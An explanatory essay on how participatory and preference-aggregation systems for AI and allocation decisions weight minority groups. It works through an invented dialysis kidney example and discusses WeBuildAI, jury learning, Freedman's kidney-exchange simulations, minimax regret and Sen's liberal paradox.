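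In this two-group model, respondents have no reason to exaggerate if each weight is set to the median answer instead of the average, but a united majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. If the system instead follows the views of one respondent picked at random, the minority's chance of being followed equals its share of respondents, and nobody gains by lying. But economists have called such lotteries unattractive because they leave too much to chance.

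### A minority of 5%

An invented example makes it easier to compare the remedies. A kidney could go to a patient who has spent eight years on dialysis (option A) or to one who has spent two years on it but would live slightly longer with the transplant (option B). People who have been on dialysis themselves make up 5% of respondents, and they choose A 90% of the time. Everyone else chooses A 35% of the time. Total support for A is

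0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.3775

so the system picks B. If the minority had been unanimous, support for A would have risen only to 38.25%. To produce a tie, the minority would need a share of the weight *w* such that

0.90*w* + 0.35(1 − *w*) = 0.50

which gives *w* = 0.27. Each answer from someone with experience of dialysis would then count about seven times as much as anyone else's.

The original result may still have been fair, since 62% of the answers favoured B. A designer who gives some people seven times the usual weight needs a reason, such as what those people know or what they stand to lose.

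### More respondents and separate models

Recruiting more people from a small group gives a better estimate of what the group thinks. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 50 who had been on dialysis, and the margin of error on the 90% figure for that group would be about eight points. With 500 of them, it would be under three points.

But a better estimate doesn't give the group more influence. If the designer counts the 500 as 5% of the population, B wins as before. If she forgets to adjust and adds their answers to those of the other 950, A wins with 54%. Extra recruitment can change the result by accident. A designer who wants that outcome should choose the weight openly.

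She could also fit a separate model to each group. This would show that one group strongly prefers A and the other leans towards B, a difference that is lost in a single model. A chatbot might use both models to answer different users differently, but a hospital with one kidney can give it to only one patient.

### Letting people's models vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, to try a system in which a model of each participant votes on that person's behalf. The charity collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. A fifth of these organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would help people in greater need but would often mean longer drives for the volunteers.

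The study began with 23 participants, including staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the organisations that received food. Each answered dozens of pairwise comparisons, which the researchers used to build a model of that person's priorities. Many also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared their rules with the model built from their choices, 10 preferred the model. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, a Borda count combines the rankings, and a member of staff chooses from the top twelve. In a test on past donations, the algorithm spread food more evenly than the charity's staff had, without losing efficiency.

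All but one participant wanted some groups to have more influence than others. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since only three staff members took part, each had about 15% of the votes. The participants' main reason for giving staff the most votes was that staff ran the service and knew most about it. That is a good reason to trust staff about whether a pantry can hand out food quickly, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how many extra miles are worth travelling to serve a poorer neighbourhood.

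The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the service worked and that the charity didn't have their contact details, so employees of the recipient organisations represented them. This is a serious gap, because the people who ate the food had the most to gain from a fairer distribution. But since the weights are public, anyone can see the gap and object to it.

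Voting by models can also make a minority's position worse. In the dialysis example, suppose each person outside the minority is torn and picks A 35% of the time. A model of such a person would vote for B every time, so support for A would fall from 37.75% to 5%. If instead 35% of them always pick A, the vote would leave A's support almost unchanged. A designer therefore needs to know whether individuals are torn or firmly disagree with each other before letting models vote.

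### Choosing a jury

In Gordon and colleagues' system, the operator of a classifier decides whose judgments it should follow. The researchers trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate any comment. The operator chooses the makeup of an imaginary 12-person jury, such as six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system picks people who fit that description, predicts their ratings, repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result. The operator can choose a different makeup for each kind of comment, such as more religious members for comments about religion.

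Modelling individuals made the predictions fairer as well as more accurate. A standard classifier's average error was 1.12 points on the toxicity scale for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The new system's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

To find out what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design one for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters, which was 74% white. On average, the juries changed 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had already divided people. The choice of jury therefore matters, but these results don't show that the new decisions were better.

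In the dialysis example, a jury with three seats for people who have been on dialysis would cast an average of 5.85 of its 12 votes for A, and a jury with four such seats would cast 6.4. Moving one seat therefore changes the likely winner, which gives whoever assigns the seats a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their juries so that outsiders can challenge them. They also worry that a company could blame the jury for decisions that are really its own.

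More recent work mostly proposes general frameworks. In *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) argue that earlier participatory systems were too closely tied to one setting and propose a method meant to apply more widely. Bachmann and colleagues (2026) want collective decisions at every stage of building an AI system, including whether to build it at all, and expect that each group's weight may have to change between stages, but they don't test a particular mechanism. Bell and colleagues' 2026 constitution for language models, which is meant to keep different values represented, is closer to a working successor.

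### A kidney model with many kinds of respondent

Freedman's 2020 model of the kidney survey assumes that respondents differ in how much weight they give to age, drinking and cancer. It estimates the average weights and how far people vary around them, assuming the weights follow a bell curve. Because it keeps each person's 28 answers together, it can distinguish someone who consistently puts drinking first from someone who answers erratically.

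When a new patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this range, as if picking an imaginary respondent. It uses these weights to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. As in the original study, the scores can't reduce the number of transplants.

Freedman ran 50 five-year simulations of this algorithm, the original one with a single set of scores, and one that treated all patients equally. All three matched about 62% of patients. The original algorithm matched almost every patient from the most popular profile. With the random draws, each profile's chance of a match fell between its chances under the other two algorithms, so patients from unpopular profiles were more likely to be matched than under the original.

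She also recorded how highly the imaginary respondent for each donor ranked the patient who received the kidney, from 1 (best) to 8. The median across simulations was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with equal treatment. She concludes that the new algorithm satisfies the group's preferences better. But the test favours that algorithm, which chose patients using the same random draws as the test, while the other two ignored them. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, and the median was less than half a place better than with the single set of scores.

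A bell curve may also misrepresent a population split into two firm camps, because it puts many people in the middle, where there are few or none. A model with a separate average for each camp would fit better, though researchers would have to decide how many camps to look for.

For patients, the method works a little like a lottery. A 70-year-old heavy drinker no longer loses nearly every tie, because some draws favour him, but two identical patients can fare differently. That would be hard to explain to the one who lost, but a random draw still seems better than letting software details break the tie.

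### Protecting the worst-off group

A designer can choose the option that minimises the largest regret of any group, instead of following the average. A group's regret is the gap between its support for its favourite option and its support for the option chosen. If the hospital picks B, the dialysis group's regret is 90 − 10 = 80 points. If it picks A, everyone else's regret is 65 − 35 = 30 points, so under this rule the hospital would pick A.

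The result would be the same if the minority were 0.05% of the population instead of 5%, because the rule ignores the size of a group. Ignoring size makes sense when a small group faces a severe harm, but not when it merely has strong opinions. The rule also gives groups a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues warn that a rule of this kind, which other researchers used in a project on allocating scarce supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, may be open to strategic voting.

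### Rights that no majority can override

Some decisions arguably shouldn't depend on anyone else's answers. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, which gives each person the final say over certain matters. For example, someone who objects to nudity can have her own phone block it, whatever other users think. They suggest that in a shared system such as medical triage, a doctor or an elected representative might have a veto.

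Sen showed in 1970 that individuals' rights to decide some matters for themselves can conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose a kidney from an elderly donor could go to Ann, to Ben or to nobody, and Ann and Ben each have the right to accept or refuse it. Ann thinks it is too risky to use, but she would rather take the risk herself than let Ben take it. Ben wants it used, preferably for Ann, who is sicker, and otherwise for himself. Ann refuses it and Ben accepts it, so Ben gets the kidney, although both would have preferred Ann to have it. Most people would accept this result, because giving Ann the kidney would mean operating on her against her will.

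Fixed rules of this kind, such as a ban on considering race in a kidney exchange, don't depend on how many people object. But they can't settle the dialysis example, because both patients have the same rights. Someone also has to write the rules, and Baum and Slavkovik call decisions about what to leave to individuals "deeply moral" rather than technical.

### Prejudice, overlapping groups and chance

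Some minority views deserve less influence. If 5% of respondents want patients of their own race to come first, a method of combining answers that favours small groups with strong opinions would give their view more weight. A designer can instead reserve extra weight for social minorities or the people affected, but these groups also have prejudiced members, and Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. A rule that race never counts prevents this more reliably than any set of weights, because nobody has to identify the prejudiced respondents.

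People also belong to several groups at once. The form the moderators filled in had seven options for race, four for gender and four for politics, or 112 combinations for 12 seats. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the jurors moderators requested because the dataset had too few people with the right combination of traits. In a kidney survey, a nurse who has donated a kidney and whose son is on dialysis belongs to at least three groups. If each group has a fixed share of the votes, the designer has to decide whether the nurse votes once or three times.

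Small groups also give unreliable results. In the American kidney survey, 5% of the respondents is 14 people, so one person changing her mind would shift the group's result by seven percentage points. If the 14 people who chose the least popular profile over the most popular one really shared a minority view, a single model unfairly treats that view as an error. But if they clicked carelessly, a rule that protects small groups would give their mistakes extra weight.

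Whoever defines the groups can affect these results. If the designer of the dialysis survey defined the minority as everyone with kidney disease, including people who have never needed dialysis, the minority's support for A might fall well below 90%. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that their formal methods can help evaluate efforts to include marginalised people but can't replace the work of finding them.

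### When few people know what the minority knows

A view may be rare because few people have had the experience behind it. In the dialysis example, the 5% may favour the patient who has waited eight years because they know how much worse the later years are. To give A a majority without any extra weight, support among the other 95% would have to exceed

(0.50 − 0.045) / 0.95 = 0.479

or about 48%, up from 35%. Teaching them enough to raise their support by 13 points would have the same effect on the result as giving each member of the minority seven times the usual weight.

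The hospital could test this by giving a random half of the other respondents an account of long-term dialysis written by patients. If more than 48% of those who read it choose A, the minority was losing mainly because the others lacked its knowledge, and the hospital can weight the informed answers equally. If support stays at 35% even among those who understood the account, the two groups may have different values, and any extra weight would have to be justified by the minority's right to a say.

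Freedman suggests letting experts correct or moderate the results of a survey, but experts may not know what the minority knows either. Similarly, researchers who clean survey data by discarding respondents whose answers fit the model badly may remove the few who understood the question best. They should first ask those respondents to explain their choices.
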